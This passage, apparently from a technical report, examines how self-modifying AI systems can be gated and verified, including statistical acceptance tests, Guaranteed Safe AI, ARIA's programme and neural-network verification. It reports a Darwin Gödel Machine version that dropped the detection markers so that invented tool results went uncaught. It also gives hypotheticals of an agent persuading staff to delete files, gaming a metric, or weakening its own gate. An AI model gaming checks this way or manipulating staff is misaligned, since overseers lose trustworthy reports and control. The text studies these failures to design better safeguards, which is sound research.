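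TRUST uses a language model to set each candidate's share of the budget, based on the candidate's description and earlier feedback. The share must be set before the test begins. If it is badly chosen, the system may miss improvements, but the bound still holds, so this is a good way to use an unreliable component.

The correction for reused data is less well justified. TRUST draws its test tasks from a fixed pool, so later candidates may do well on tasks that shaped them. For each draw, the gate calculates the probability that the task has already been used and requires proportionally more evidence. In the main experiment, the correction to the difference in scores is at most two points. The theorem assumes that reuse never inflates a bad candidate's apparent result by more than the correction, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot identify the right correction from data. In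 one of their tests, 23 per cent of accepted updates were not improvements when they left the correction out, but all were improvements when they tripled it.

They compared five gates on two question-answering benchmarks and one coding benchmark, each with two language models. Every combination had five runs of 30 rounds, with 200 tasks for validation and 300 separate tasks for measuring the results. TRUST had a budget of q = 0.30 and a tolerance of ε = 0.10. The greedy gate accepted any candidate that scored higher in validation, and PACE controlled errors in each round separately. The other two gates used versions of the Statistical Gödel Machine's test. Averaged over the six combinations, the results were:

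| Gate | Final gain, in points | Accepted updates that were no improvement | Improving candidates accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 23.6 | 45.59% | 51% |
| PACE | 22.4 | 1.1% | 8% |
| Statistical Gödel Machine, Hoeffding test | 2.8 | 0% | 0.6% |
| Statistical Gödel Machine, Bernstein test | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| TRUST | 24.8 | 2.78% | 14% |

TRUST reduced the share of inferior updates from 45.59 to 2.78 per cent and had the highest average gain. The two Statistical Gödel Machine gates accepted a total of three updates across all their runs, largely because they had little data. With 200 comparisons and an allowance of 0.025, the fixed-sample test described above accepts a candidate only if its measured gain exceeds 19 points.

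The result is promising, but the evidence is limited. The reported averages and standard errors imply that all of TRUST's inferior updates occurred in two of its 30 runs, so one more bad run could have changed the 2.78 per cent figure noticeably. The greedy gate finished only 1.2 points behind, although nearly half the updates it accepted were inferior. TRUST's clearer advantage was that its score hardly ever fell during a run. The largest drop in each run averaged 0.05 points for TRUST and 5 points for the greedy gate.

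The formal guarantee is also much weaker than the experimental result. With these settings, it allows an expected 30 per cent of accepted updates to lose ten points or more. Updates that lose nine points each don't count as errors, so ten of them could ruin the system without violating the bound. Feng and colleagues warned about this problem, known as bio-creep. Also comparing each candidate with the original version would limit the total loss.

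### Average scores and rare violations

All these gates certify an average score on a declared distribution of tasks, which is a poor substitute for a limit that must never be broken. Suppose a new spending rule handles 2 per cent more invoices correctly than the old one, but pays €5,000 by mistake on one invoice in 100,000. If the gate tests the rule on 59,000 invoices, there is a 55 per cent chance that the mistake never occurs in the test. If it occurs once, it lowers the average by about 0.00002, against a gain of 0.02, and the gate will almost certainly accept the rule. That decision is correct by the gate's own criterion, because the average has improved. Wu and colleagues state that their result does not bound catastrophic losses.

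Separating old successes from old failures doesn't solve this. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that rewrite the software around a fixed language model. A gate measures how much each candidate version gains on tasks where the current agent fails, and how much its results change on tasks where the current agent succeeds. The gate accepts the candidate only if the gain outweighs the largest loss that the permitted change in results could cause, with a margin for measurement error. Under the paper's sampling conditions, the guaranteed gains then add up over a run with high probability.

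The second measurement is still an average. If the rule allows it to reach 0.02, the new version can fail completely on 2 per cent of the tasks the old one always handled, and those might be the tasks where failure matters most. The rule also stops approving improvements once the agent is very good. With a failure rate of 10 per cent, a permitted change of 0.02 and a total measurement error of 0.03, this happens when the average score reaches 1 − 0.9 × 0.02 − 0.03 = 0.952. Cai and colleagues show that a rule that measures each candidate's actual losses can approve improvements beyond this point, though smaller gains may need ever more testing.

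Engineers can test for violations directly by running the candidate on n random cases and rejecting it if it breaks the limit even once. If its true violation rate is p or more, the chance that it passes is at most e^(−pn). To rule out a rate of one in a million with the first attempt's allowance of 0.025, they need about 3.7 million clean cases, and at the thousandth attempt they need about 17 million. That may be feasible for a program that reads simulated invoices, but hardly for an agent that spends hours on each task. A candidate that passes might still break the limit once in ten million cases. The comparison with €1,000 in fixed code rules out every such case and takes very little computation, so a statistical gate works best on top of hard limits, as a way to choose the most useful of the permitted versions.

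### When updates change the tasks

The declared distribution also has to match the tasks the system will face. A follow-up to the study of medical models, *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020), points out that the earlier policies control their error rate only if the data come independently from a single distribution throughout the period. This condition often fails because hospitals buy new scanners and treat different patients. Cai and colleagues allow for such changes by subtracting the accumulated shift in the distribution from the guaranteed gains, so a large shift can eliminate them.

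A self-modifying system may itself cause a shift in its data. If a new spending rule pays short invoices first, suppliers may start splitting long ones, and the program will then face invoices unlike those in the test. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) focuses on this feedback. Its architecture, SEA, keeps the base language model frozen and lets the agent change only the software around the model and a small component that selects strategy instructions. A gate that builds on the Statistical Gödel Machine checks changes to the software, using a wider margin of error when updates affect the data more strongly.

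Some theory supports this. Earlier work on predictions that influence what they predict shows that repeated retraining converges if each update changes the data only slightly and the loss function has a suitable shape. Sengupta doesn't prove that an agent's updates meet these conditions, and he leaves it as an open conjecture that the guarantees still hold inside the loop. His experiments don't settle it either. On 52 coding tasks, SEA's mechanisms raised the number solved from 24 to 28 with one model and from 29 to 34 with another, in single runs. But he left the gate for software changes out of these runs because it took too long, so they provide no evidence about how well it works.

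### A ceiling for gates with limited evidence

A stronger objection is that gates of this kind must eventually stop accepting changes. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, a March 2026 preprint by Arsenios Scrivens, makes this argument. It has apparently not been peer reviewed. Scrivens considers a classifier that uses some measured features of each change to judge whether the change is safe. The features of safe and unsafe changes overlap, so a classifier that accepts some safe changes must also accept some unsafe ones.

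His main calculation assumes that a change's features boil down to one number with a bell-shaped distribution, whose mean is higher for safe changes. The separation Δ is the distance between the two means in standard deviations. If the false acceptance rates over N changes may add up to at most B, the best possible classifier accepts an expected

N · Φ(Φ⁻¹(B/N) + Δ)

safe changes when all N are safe, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With a million changes, a total budget of 1 and a separation of 1, each change gets a false acceptance rate of one in a million, and the classifier accepts only about 87 safe changes. Scrivens compares this with a verifier that never accepts an unsafe change and accepts half of the safe ones, or 500,000.

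The calculation is correct, but it depends on the separation staying fixed. An engineer who can test each change several times isn't stuck with it. If every test gives an independent measurement with a separation of 1, averaging m of them gives a separation of √m:

| Tests per change | Combined separation | Safe changes accepted out of a million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 87 |
| 4 | 2 | 2,900 |
| 9 | 3 | 40,000 |
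| 25 | 5 | 597,000 |

With 25 tests per change, the classifier accepts more safe changes than the verifier in the comparison, at the same total risk. Scrivens reports separations between 0.059 and 0.091 for three physical systems. At those values, the same result would take roughly 3,000 to 7,200 independent tests per change, which is demanding but not impossible. In the Statistical Gödel Machine, too, a modest increase in data compensates for a much stricter test.

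More evidence helps only if it contains new information about safety. Rereading the same features adds nothing, and neither does testing on ordinary tasks if the unsafe changes misbehave only in rare situations. If an unsafe spending rule overspends on one simulated day in 100,000, each change must pass about 1.4 million simulated days without overspending to achieve a false acceptance rate of one in a million. Changes that barely cross the boundary are even harder to detect. The ceiling therefore applies to statistical gates that put a fixed effort into each change, but not to statistical gates in general.

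Wu and colleagues prove a related result for their own kind of gate. If each attempt can produce only a limited strength of evidence, and the error allowances add up to a finite total, the gate will almost surely accept only finitely many changes. The proof gives no practical estimate of when the acceptances will stop. For tests with at most 512 yes-or-no observations, it bounds the expected number of acceptances by 2⁵¹² (a number with more than 150 digits) times the error budget.

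### What the sound verifier assumes

Scrivens's alternative is a verifier that accepts a new version if its parameters lie close enough to those of a version known to be safe. It requires four things:

- a starting version that engineers have already verified;
- a margin m, the distance between that version's behaviour and the nearest violation;
- a Lipschitz constant L, which limits how much behaviour can change for a given change in the parameters;
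- a declared list of situations to which the margin and the constant apply.

If L is a valid limit on how much the system's behaviour changes per unit of parameter change, any version within m/L of the starting one changes its behaviour by less than the safety margin m, so it stays safe in the listed situations. For example, if a robot keeps at least 10 centimetres away from every obstacle on the list, and moving its parameters by one unit shifts its path by at most 50 centimetres, every version within 0.2 units is safe. The guarantee doesn't cover obstacles that aren't on the list.

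The hardest part for a large model is finding L. Scrivens estimated it for GPT-2, a small language model, from 100 random directions and multiplied the result by five. All 50 altered versions that he sampled inside the permitted region were safe, but an estimate from random directions could miss the one direction in which behaviour changes fastest, and an optimising system might well find it. "Safe" also meant only that the model's average prediction error on a set of texts stayed below a threshold. For larger models he derives L by formula, but for one with seven billion parameters the resulting permitted region has room for only about two training steps.

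The system may also accept 500,000 changes without getting much better, because every accepted version lies within the same small region around the original. Moving beyond that region requires a new verified starting point with its own margin.

The contrast between classifiers and verifiers is less fundamental than Scrivens suggests. Both apply a yes-or-no rule, but his verifier works because it uses all the parameters and relies on a theorem about them, while his classifiers use only a few features. In the full space of parameters, the region around the safe version contains no unsafe changes, so the overlap between safe and unsafe changes that limits the classifiers doesn't exist there. A gate is limited by the information it uses about each change, whether that comes from a proof or from tests.

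### Keeping the system able to learn

A system can also change itself so that test results stop being informative. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, show when this happens. They consider all the prediction rules a system could reach by modifying itself, and measure how flexible this family is by its VC dimension, the largest number of examples for which the family contains a rule for every possible combination of yes-or-no answers.

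Rules of the form "pay every invoice below some amount" have a VC dimension of 1. For any single invoice, one such rule pays it and another doesn't, but no such rule pays only the larger of two invoices. Rules that use a polynomial of degree d to separate the invoices to pay from the others have a VC dimension of d + 1. If the program may keep raising the degree whenever this improves its fit to past invoices, the dimension has no limit.

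Wang and colleagues prove that the system stays able to learn if and only if the family of all rules it can reach has a finite VC dimension. Able to learn means that some fixed number of examples is enough to find a nearly optimal rule with high probability, whatever distribution the examples come from. If the dimension is finite, a large enough sample gives reliable estimates for all the rules in the family at once. If it is infinite, the family can fit any answers to a sample of any size, so a perfect fit is not evidence that a rule will work on new cases.

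The limit has to apply to everything the system could become, like the invariant at the start of this report, and not just to each version separately. A family with a single rule has a VC dimension of zero, but a system that can move to any such family can reach every possible rule.

They use this result to derive a rule with two gates. Cai and colleagues also call their rule "Two-Gate", but it is a different rule. One gate requires the error on a validation set to fall by at least 2ε + τ, where ε bounds the measurement error and τ is the smallest improvement worth having. The other requires the new version to stay within a family whose limit the designers fixed before they saw the validation data. With ε = 0.02 and τ = 0.01, the measured error must fall by at least five percentage points, which guarantees a true improvement of at least one point. If the error starts at 30 per cent and the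 best version in the family has an error of 10 per cent, the system can make at most 20 such changes.

The same validation set can serve for all of them, because the bound covers every rule in the family simultaneously. This avoids both the fresh data that the Statistical Gödel Machine needs and the uncertain correction in TRUST. But flexible models require very large validation sets. Ignoring constants, ε is about the square root of the ratio of the VC dimension to the number of validation examples. For a family with a dimension of one million, an ε of 0.01 would take around ten billion examples. Large neural networks often learn from far fewer examples than such worst-case bounds require, so a system that exceeds the limit loses this guarantee but may still learn well.

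The theorem assumes independent examples from one fixed distribution. It concerns average error, so a system that remains able to learn can still overspend. It also depends on the gates staying in place. Wang and colleagues note that a system may have a reason to weaken the gate that restricts its rules if it gains from more flexible ones. They suggest making the gates immutable, enforcing them from outside the system, or requiring every change to a gate to preserve the same limit on the reachable family. They don't claim to have settled who would check that last requirement.

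## What the bounds describe: specifications and models of the world

Even a gate that nobody can weaken checks only the rules someone has written down. Suppose the company with the spending program also has an AI agent that manages its archive of old invoices, and the company wants to be sure the agent never destroys any. An engineer writes the rule "never issue a delete command" and adds a filter to the protected layer that blocks all such commands. A proof of a few lines shows that no delete command will ever get through, however the agent rewrites itself.

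The agent saves a summary under the name "invoices-march". A file with that name already holds 400 invoices, so the storage system replaces it. The filter allows the command because it is a save command. The invoices are lost even though the agent follows the rule and the proof is valid.

The rule restricted outputs, whereas the company cared about effects. Let D(t) be the set of invoices that people can still read at time t, c(t) the agent's command, and e(t) whatever other programs and people do to the storage. The two bounds are then:

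- written bound: c(t) is never "delete";
- intended bound: D(t+1) contains every invoice in D(t).

Getting from one to the other takes a model of how the storage responds:

D(t+1) = F(D(t), c(t), e(t)).

The written bound implies the intended one only if, under F, "delete" is the only command that can remove an invoice. Saving another file under an invoice's name also removes the invoice, so the implication fails.

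The engineer now adopts the intended bound as the specification and allows the agent only to read files and to create files under unused names. In the engineer's model, no permitted command can remove an invoice. But the model omits a clean-up program that deletes the oldest files whenever the disk is more than 95 per cent full. The agent writes enough summaries to trigger this program, which deletes the invoices from 2019. This time the error was in the model rather than the specification, as with the controller whose corrections had only half the assumed effect.

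A specification can also require too much. If customers have a legal right to have their personal data erased, a program that never loses any data will make the company break the law. A verifier cannot detect such mistakes, because it takes the specification and the model as given.

### The Guaranteed Safe AI programme

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a position paper by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and 15 others, proposes a research programme based on a world model and a safety specification. The world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, and the specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a certificate that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. The AI system may remain a black box.

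The paper grades each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked, not by how easy it would be to build:

| Component | Lower levels | Middle levels | Higher levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | 0: none; 1: a trained black-box simulator | 2: learned causal models that pass tests against human-made ones; 3: causal models that experts have fully audited | 4: models with a proof that they are sound abstractions of physical laws; 5: no model, because the specification covers every possible world |
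| Specification (0–7) | 0: none; 1: the intuitions of human judges; 2: ordinary language that a black-box AI interprets | 3: hand-written rules for limited properties; 4: logic that relies on neural networks for some concepts; 5: AI-written parts that people audit | 6: hand-written rules for comprehensive properties; 7: everything people might want, in all contexts |
| Verifier (0–10) | 0: no quantitative guarantee; 1–3: increasingly systematic tests | 4–7: automated searches for failures, some of which would cover every input if they ran forever | 8: known coverage after a finite time; 9: a sound bound on the chance of failure; 10: the same, with a proof short enough for people to read |

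Strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above, but a high grade for one component doesn't make up for a poor choice elsewhere. Level 5 for world models requires a specification that holds in every possible world. Such a specification can hardly guarantee that no invoice will disappear, since in some possible worlds the disk fails whatever the agent does. It can still forbid delete commands, so the archive's original rule would qualify for the highest grade. At level 4 for specifications, a neural network may define a word such as "harm". A proof then shows that the network won't classify the outcome as harmful, but people may disagree with the network.

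Designers can mix levels within one system, for example by modelling sensors rigorously and social effects more loosely. This is sensible, but a guarantee that depends on both models is only as reliable as the looser one.

Harm is also hard to define. A specification that forbids a chatbot from giving harmful advice would have to cover what people do with the advice, and people disagree about borderline cases. Designers often use a measurable substitute instead, but it may stop tracking what they care about once a system optimises it, a problem known as Goodhart's law. For example, the company might measure the health of its archive by the share of files that open without an error. The agent could then raise that share by replacing files with empty ones, which always open. The better a system becomes at optimising, the more accurate its specification has to be, so one that was adequate for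 the first version may not be adequate for later ones.

One way to avoid analysing a neural network is to extract part of its knowledge and rewrite it as ordinary code with a proof. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists this among several approaches to guaranteed safety. It illustrates the limits of this approach with the example of a physicist, who can usually program a method she has discovered for steering a rocket, but not how she recognises her mother's face. It also describes world models with formal guarantees as still "challenging to construct".

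### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

In 2024, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public research funder, began a programme to put these ideas into practice. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the programme's founding thesis, describes a planned "gatekeeper" that would let an AI system act only within agreed limits. Advanced AI would help experts write a mathematical model of a task and its safety requirements. The AI would then search for proofs that a second AI system, trained to be easier to verify, met those requirements.

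The programme had separate strands for tools, machine learning and applications. Dalrymple, its first director, wanted a demonstration in at least one narrow field, such as balancing an electricity grid, where full use would be worth billions of pounds. He hoped this would help persuade rival developers to use advanced AI only with quantitative guarantees. He thought they might cooperate if this approach took less than 15 years and meanwhile yielded more than 5 per cent of the value of unconstrained AI.

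ARIA abandoned the machine-learning strand in 2025, shortly before applications for its second phase closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple wrote that every leading model of the past year had exceeded his expectations. He now expected many of the necessary capabilities to arrive without a dedicated team, and would probably have selected none of the applicants. ARIA redirected the £18 million set aside for this work to the tools.

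ARIA also changed the applications, dropping a planned call for projects on cyber-physical systems, in which software controls machines or infrastructure, and making cybersecurity the main focus. Existing projects could run to their scheduled end. Nora Ammann, who took over from Dalrymple as director, adds in the revised thesis of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, that international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. She therefore aims to make society more resilient to AI. ARIA's programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, lists total funding of £59 million for the programme, of which £22 million supports eight cybersecurity projects. Their subjects range from containing AI agents to protecting code on Android devices. The programme is due to finish at the end of 2027.

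There is good evidence that proofs can work in this field. In HACMS, an American military research programme, software with formally verified components withstood sustained attacks by expert testers, including on a helicopter that can carry a crew. One component was seL4, the core of an operating system. But the effort such proofs require has grown steeply with the size of the software, and ARIA is betting that AI can reduce it.

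ARIA attributes its change of direction to the speed of AI progress, not to difficulty with modelling, but the programme will now provide less evidence on whether anyone can model the physical world well enough for a proof. A firewall, which Dalrymple suggested as a first test, handles data packets in known formats, whereas an electricity grid depends on the weather and on millions of customers. A verified firewall also protects a network from a hostile AI but does not bound what that AI does elsewhere.

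Ammann expects that as AI systems take over more of the proving, trust will depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to check. The programme is therefore also funding tools that find edge cases and hidden assumptions. For the archive, a useful tool would flag the case where the disk is full.

### What neural-network verification can prove

The most mature proofs about learned systems concern individual neural networks. A small example shows how they work. Let a network receive a number x between −1 and 1 and calculate

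h₁ = max(0, x), h₂ = max(0, −x), y = h₁ + h₂.

The requirement is that y never exceed 1.5. A verifier can first calculate a range for each part. Both h₁ and h₂ lie between 0 and 1, so y is at most 2, which doesn't prove the requirement. This estimate is too high because h₁ and h₂ can't both be 1. The verifier therefore splits the problem into two cases. If x is zero or positive, h₂ is 0, and if x is negative, h₁ is 0. In both cases y is at most 1, which proves the requirement for every x in the range.

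Each split can double the number of cases, so 50 splits could produce about a quadrillion. Much of the research in this field is about finding tighter ranges so that fewer splits are needed. α,β-CROWN, the tool that won the 2025 International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, combines range-finding with splitting and runs the calculations on graphics processors. NeuralSAT came second and PyRAT third among seven tools.

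Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe the 25 sets of problems that the competition used. The properties fall into several types:

- Robustness: the network's answer stays the same when its input changes slightly.
- Output ranges: given inputs in one range, the output stays in another, for example when a network estimates the remaining life of an aircraft part.
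- Monotonicity: a larger input never produces a smaller output.
- Stability: a neural controller brings a machine back towards rest, as shown by a Lyapunov function.

The networks ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million. The largest, an image classifier, was about one fiftieth the size of a language model with seven billion parameters. The competition also included two vision transformers, which use the same basic design as language models, but their designers had cut them down to two or three layers and fewer than 80,000 parameters. Companies, university groups and some of the tools' own developers proposed the networks and properties. The tools did not necessarily solve every problem. A tool lost 150 points for a wrong answer, as many as it earned for 15 correct ones. The penalty matters because not every tool was sound. SobolBox, which came last, samples inputs and can declare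 a network safe without a proof.

These properties are also much narrower than safety. For the vision transformers, a robustness proof covers every image that differs from one given picture by at most 1/255 in each of its 3,072 colour values. That includes roughly 10¹⁴⁶⁵ digital images, far more than anyone could test, but they all look the same to a person, and each new picture needs its own proof. Both transformers classified only about 60 per cent of ordinary test images correctly, and a proof can show that a network gives the same answer for all the images around a picture even when that answer is wrong.

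Changing the weights also creates a new verification problem, because Kaulen and colleagues define each problem by a property, a time limit and one particular network. Suppose training multiplies the output of the small network above by a weight w, which was 1 when the verifier ran. If an update raises w to 1.2, y stays below 1.5, but the old certificate doesn't establish this, so someone has to run the verifier again. If an update raises w to 1.6, the requirement fails.

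An engineer could instead prove once that the requirement holds for every w from 0 to 1.5. Updates that keep w in that interval would then need no new proof. The self-tuning controller with a safe interval of gains uses the same solution. For a large network, as the previous section showed, the permitted region may be too small for useful training.

Engineers may be able to reuse the old Lyapunov function. Finding one is usually much harder than checking one, so they can check the old function on the updated network before they search for another. If it passes, they have a new certificate with little extra work. If it fails, the network may still be stable, but they need a different function to prove it. A self-modifying system that updates its weights every minute therefore needs either a very fast check or a proof that covers the updates in advance.

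Larger networks and faster tools would help with the problems described here, but not with choosing the property to prove or the model to use. For example, one problem set in the 2025 International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) asks for a proof that a neural controller keeps a small drone stable. A second neural network, trained to imitate the drone's motion, stands in for the drone. A proof would cover only the imitation, and someone would still have to show how closely the real drone matches it.

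### Whether anyone can model the world well enough

That gap is the main subject of Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, which argues that proofs apply to symbols and not to the physical world. Dickson's best example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used formal verification to show that the landing software would run as designed. They had no proof that the rover would land safely, or even that a faulty transistor wouldn't stop the software. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes some 20 per cent of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from about 50 to 40 per cent.

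He argues that the most serious threats from AI are even harder to model. Proving that a DNA sequence can't harm anyone would require predicting its effects on a human body over several years. In 2022, the leading simulation of a living cell covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes, while a human body has an estimated 36 trillion cells. A model also needs data about its starting conditions. Researchers at Google produced 1,400 terabytes of data when they mapped about a millionth of a human brain, so mapping a whole brain at that resolution would produce more than a billion terabytes.

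Dickson adds that even a correct proof about a machine doesn't show that the machine actually running matches the one in the proof. Checking this would take continual inspections of its hardware and software, which users of an AI service on the internet would have no practical way to do. Self-modification makes the problem worse, since an inspection covers only the program as it was at the time.

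Zac Hatfield-Dodds takes a similar view in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He supports using AI to write verified software, but doesn't think this can replace work on the safety of AI systems themselves, partly because developers who used only verified tools would fall behind those with generally capable AI.

Supporters reply that many useful guarantees need much less. A reader's comment on Dickson's essay objects that one of the proposals concerned DNA synthesisers that provably can't make certain listed pathogens. Such a machine only has to compare sequences with a list, not simulate a body. This is a good answer for the listed pathogens, but the guarantee is again a bound on outputs, and a harmful sequence missing from the list would pass. Dickson's objection still stands against a broader proposal he quotes from *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, which is to keep the risk of harmful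 applications below a stated bound for any sequence.

The same division applies to software. Engineers mainly need to analyse a program itself to prove that it resists attack, but proving that it will never damage any other program on the internet would require them to model all those other programs, including their undiscovered faults.

Another reply is that a model doesn't need to predict exactly what will happen. It can list a set of possibilities, called a sound over-approximation, that is certain to include what actually happens, and the verifier can then check all of them. For example, the engineer who looks after the archive can assume that the staff may do anything their passwords allow. If the verifier shows that no invoice can disappear under that assumption, the engineer doesn't need to predict what the staff will do.

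The method fails when the worst outcome the model allows is unacceptable. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a reply by a co-author of the position paper, asked how anyone could produce such an over-approximation of human psychology. If the model allows every possible reaction to a chatbot's message, no message is provably safe, and someone has to justify any exclusions. Conservative models therefore work best where something else limits the damage, such as a password or a bank's spending limit.

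Dickson also describes the programme's supporters as mostly hoping to prove failure rates of zero. Martinez Suñe, who now works on ARIA's programme, answers that a specification may permit a small, quantified risk. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* extends this to errors in the model itself. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system that provably meets its specification for n steps in the model will do so in reality with probability at least

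(1 − ε)ⁿ.

If the chance that the model is wrong on any given day, ε, is at most one in 100,000, the guarantee holds for 1,000 days with a probability of at least 99 per cent. The model therefore does not have to be perfect. But the 99 per cent figure is only as reliable as the estimate of ε, and it is hard to estimate how often a model will be wrong in ways that nobody has thought of.

Engineers can also check the assumptions while the system runs. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* suggests that an autonomous vehicle monitor whether it is still in the conditions its model covers. If it isn't, a backup system takes over, with fewer safety requirements and weaker assumptions about the surroundings. One critic, commenting on the co-author's reply, approves of such monitoring but argues that it would be pointless if people really believed they had a guarantee. But the guarantee is conditional, so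 checking its conditions is useful. For example, a proof that assumes a disk is less than 90 per cent full is more useful with a sensor that measures how full the disk is. However, a monitor can watch only for conditions its designers thought to include.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* also argues, more ambitiously, that an accurate world model must be possible, since an AI system would need one to carry out complicated and dangerous plans reliably. This doesn't follow, because a system needs to understand only enough to make one harmful plan succeed, and it can correct its mistakes along the way. A safety proof has to cover every plan the system might try, as well as side effects the system never considered.

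### When new abilities outgrow the model

These replies are most convincing when the system stays the same after people have checked its model. In a footnote, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* warns that powerful AI will probably create unprecedented situations, so designers should assume that conditions will change. A system that modifies itself can cause such a change simply by becoming more capable.

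Suppose the archive agent has always been able to send messages to the staff. Its first version sent only a nightly report, so the engineers assumed in their model that its messages would never lead anyone to delete an invoice. The fortieth version writes much better, and it scores higher when the disk has more free space. It tells an administrator that the files from before 2020 are duplicates, and he deletes them. The agent has gained no new commands and every version passed the gate, but the assumption about the staff became false as the agent's writing improved.

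For the controllers discussed earlier, the proof covered every disturbance within a fixed range. Here the range depends on the system's version, so the proof needs a range W(θ) for every θ the system might reach, where θ again stands for everything the system can change about itself. Engineers can measure how people respond to today's version, but not how they would respond to abilities that no version has had yet.

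The estimate of model error has the same weakness. The engineers may have had good reasons to set ε at one in 100,000 per day for the first version. The fortieth version could make the model wrong on one day in 100, and the engineers could not tell this from the original proof. The formula would then give only a 37 per cent chance of getting through the next 100 days without an error.

Some new abilities are easy to notice. If a version requests a new tool, such as access to the storage system's settings, the gate can reject it until someone has extended the model to cover that tool. The agent's improved writing involved no such request. To catch it, the company would have to test each version for relevant abilities, including persuasion, and decide beforehand what result would invalidate the model. Such tests provide statistical evidence at best, so a guarantee that depends on them no longer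 rests on proof alone.

Developers could also keep training a learned world model while the system operates, as *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* suggests. This might keep the model up to date, but it is risky if the agent can influence the training. If the model underestimated how often administrators follow the agent's advice, the checker would approve versions that it would reject with an accurate model, and the agent would score better as a result. The world model therefore belongs in the protected layer with the checker, and someone other than the agent has to approve changes to it.

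The company can avoid relying on the staff's behaviour by moving the archive to storage that keeps every file for ten years and lets nobody erase one sooner. The model then needs no assumptions about what the staff will do, and the guarantee holds however persuasive the agent becomes, as long as the storage works as described. But if a customer exercises a legal right to erasure, the company will need an exception, and the agent might persuade whoever can authorise it.

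## What self-modifying systems have done so far

Most self-modifying AI systems that researchers have described keep their language model fixed and change the software around it, which Wei and colleagues call the harness. The harness includes the model's instructions, its memory, the tools it can call, and the code that determines when to call the model again and when to stop. Revising a harness is cheaper than retraining a model, and a company can do it even if it only rents access to the model. People can also read a changed prompt or program, but they may need further experiments to explain how two sets of weights differ. AI companies also use existing models to help build new ones, which can change far more than a harness, but nearly all the experiments below do not change the weights.

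A fixed model can still gain abilities when its harness, the written instructions and code around it, is revised. Wei and colleagues report that GPT-5.4-nano, a small model, scored 30 per cent on spreadsheet tasks with its original harness and 78 per cent after automatic revisions to both the instructions and the code. GPT-5.5, a larger model, scored 76 per cent with only its instructions improved. The comparison did not equalise costs, but it shows why engineers can't base a limit on what a model could do with its original harness.

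### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine needed a proof before each rewrite. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with tests. They began with one simple coding agent, built on the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, that could run commands and edit files. Their program then repeated four steps:

1. It picks a parent from an archive of earlier versions, favouring those with high scores and few descendants.
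2. The parent studies the logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature and adds it to its code, which produces a new version.
3. The program tests the new version on 10 programming tasks, and on more if it does well.
4. The new version joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

The last step is a very weak acceptance test, since a version doesn't have to be better than its parent. Two ancestors of the best final agent scored lower than their parents. Keeping such versions helped the search get past dead ends, but being in the archive guarantees little more than that a version can edit code.

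After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the share of tasks solved had risen from 20 to 50 per cent on SWE-bench, a set of problems from real software projects, and from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent on Polyglot, which has exercises in several programming languages. The system's changes to itself included adding more precise editing tools and making several attempts at a task, then having a model choose the best. In a separate run where the original agent did all the rewriting, progress soon tapered off. The improvements also worked with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the system hadn't used during the run. With that model, the original harness solved 19 per cent of the SWE-bench tasks and the final one solved 59.5 per cent.

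Zhang and colleagues ran the agents in isolated environments with strict time limits, and the agents could not change how the program chose parents or maintained the archive. They found no harmful or malicious behaviour in the main runs. The results were worse in a smaller experiment, where they asked the system to fix a fault in itself.

### A check that lost its evidence

The model sometimes invented tool results. Given a long history of earlier work, it would write that it had run six tests and all had passed, when it had run nothing. Zhang and colleagues wanted the system to find a harness that prevented this fault, so they scored each version out of 2 on how well it avoided the fault in three programming tasks.

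To detect invented tool results, the agent's code added special markers to the record whenever a tool ran. A model that imitated a tool call in its own text would copy the markers too, and the check looked for these copies. The agent could not see the checking code while modifying itself and was instructed not to change the markers.

Version 114 reached the perfect score after only two modifications in its lineage, one of which replaced the markers with a different record format. The model could still invent tool results, but the check did not detect them because they no longer contained the markers. Version 96 scored 1.67 by partly solving the real problem, for example by removing invented tool calls from the text. A system that kept only the highest-scoring version would have chosen version 114.

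The published change doesn't show any plan to deceive. A comment in the new code describes it as using a structured format instead of text markers, which could pass for ordinary tidying. The scoring rule was enough to favour the change, just as a rule that rewarded low gains favoured unsafe settings in the controller discussed earlier. Zhang and colleagues saw this kind of gaming less often when the agent couldn't read the checking code.

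The checking code was intact, but it read a record produced by the agent's own code. The spending limiter that read the program's own ledger had the same weakness. A better design would keep a log of every real tool call where the agent cannot access it, and compare the calls reported in the model's output with that log. An invented test run would then have no matching entry, whatever format the agent used for its own records.

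### Systems that change how they improve

Later systems changed different parts of this process. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine rates a version's potential by the combined performance of its descendants. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes Live-SWE-Agent, which revises its own tools while working on a task. A gate for such a system would also have to operate during the task.

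In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) also let the agent rewrite the procedure that proposes its changes. The Darwin Gödel Machine used a fixed, handwritten procedure suited to programming. A hyperagent is one program containing both the part that solves tasks and the part that makes modifications, and it can edit both.

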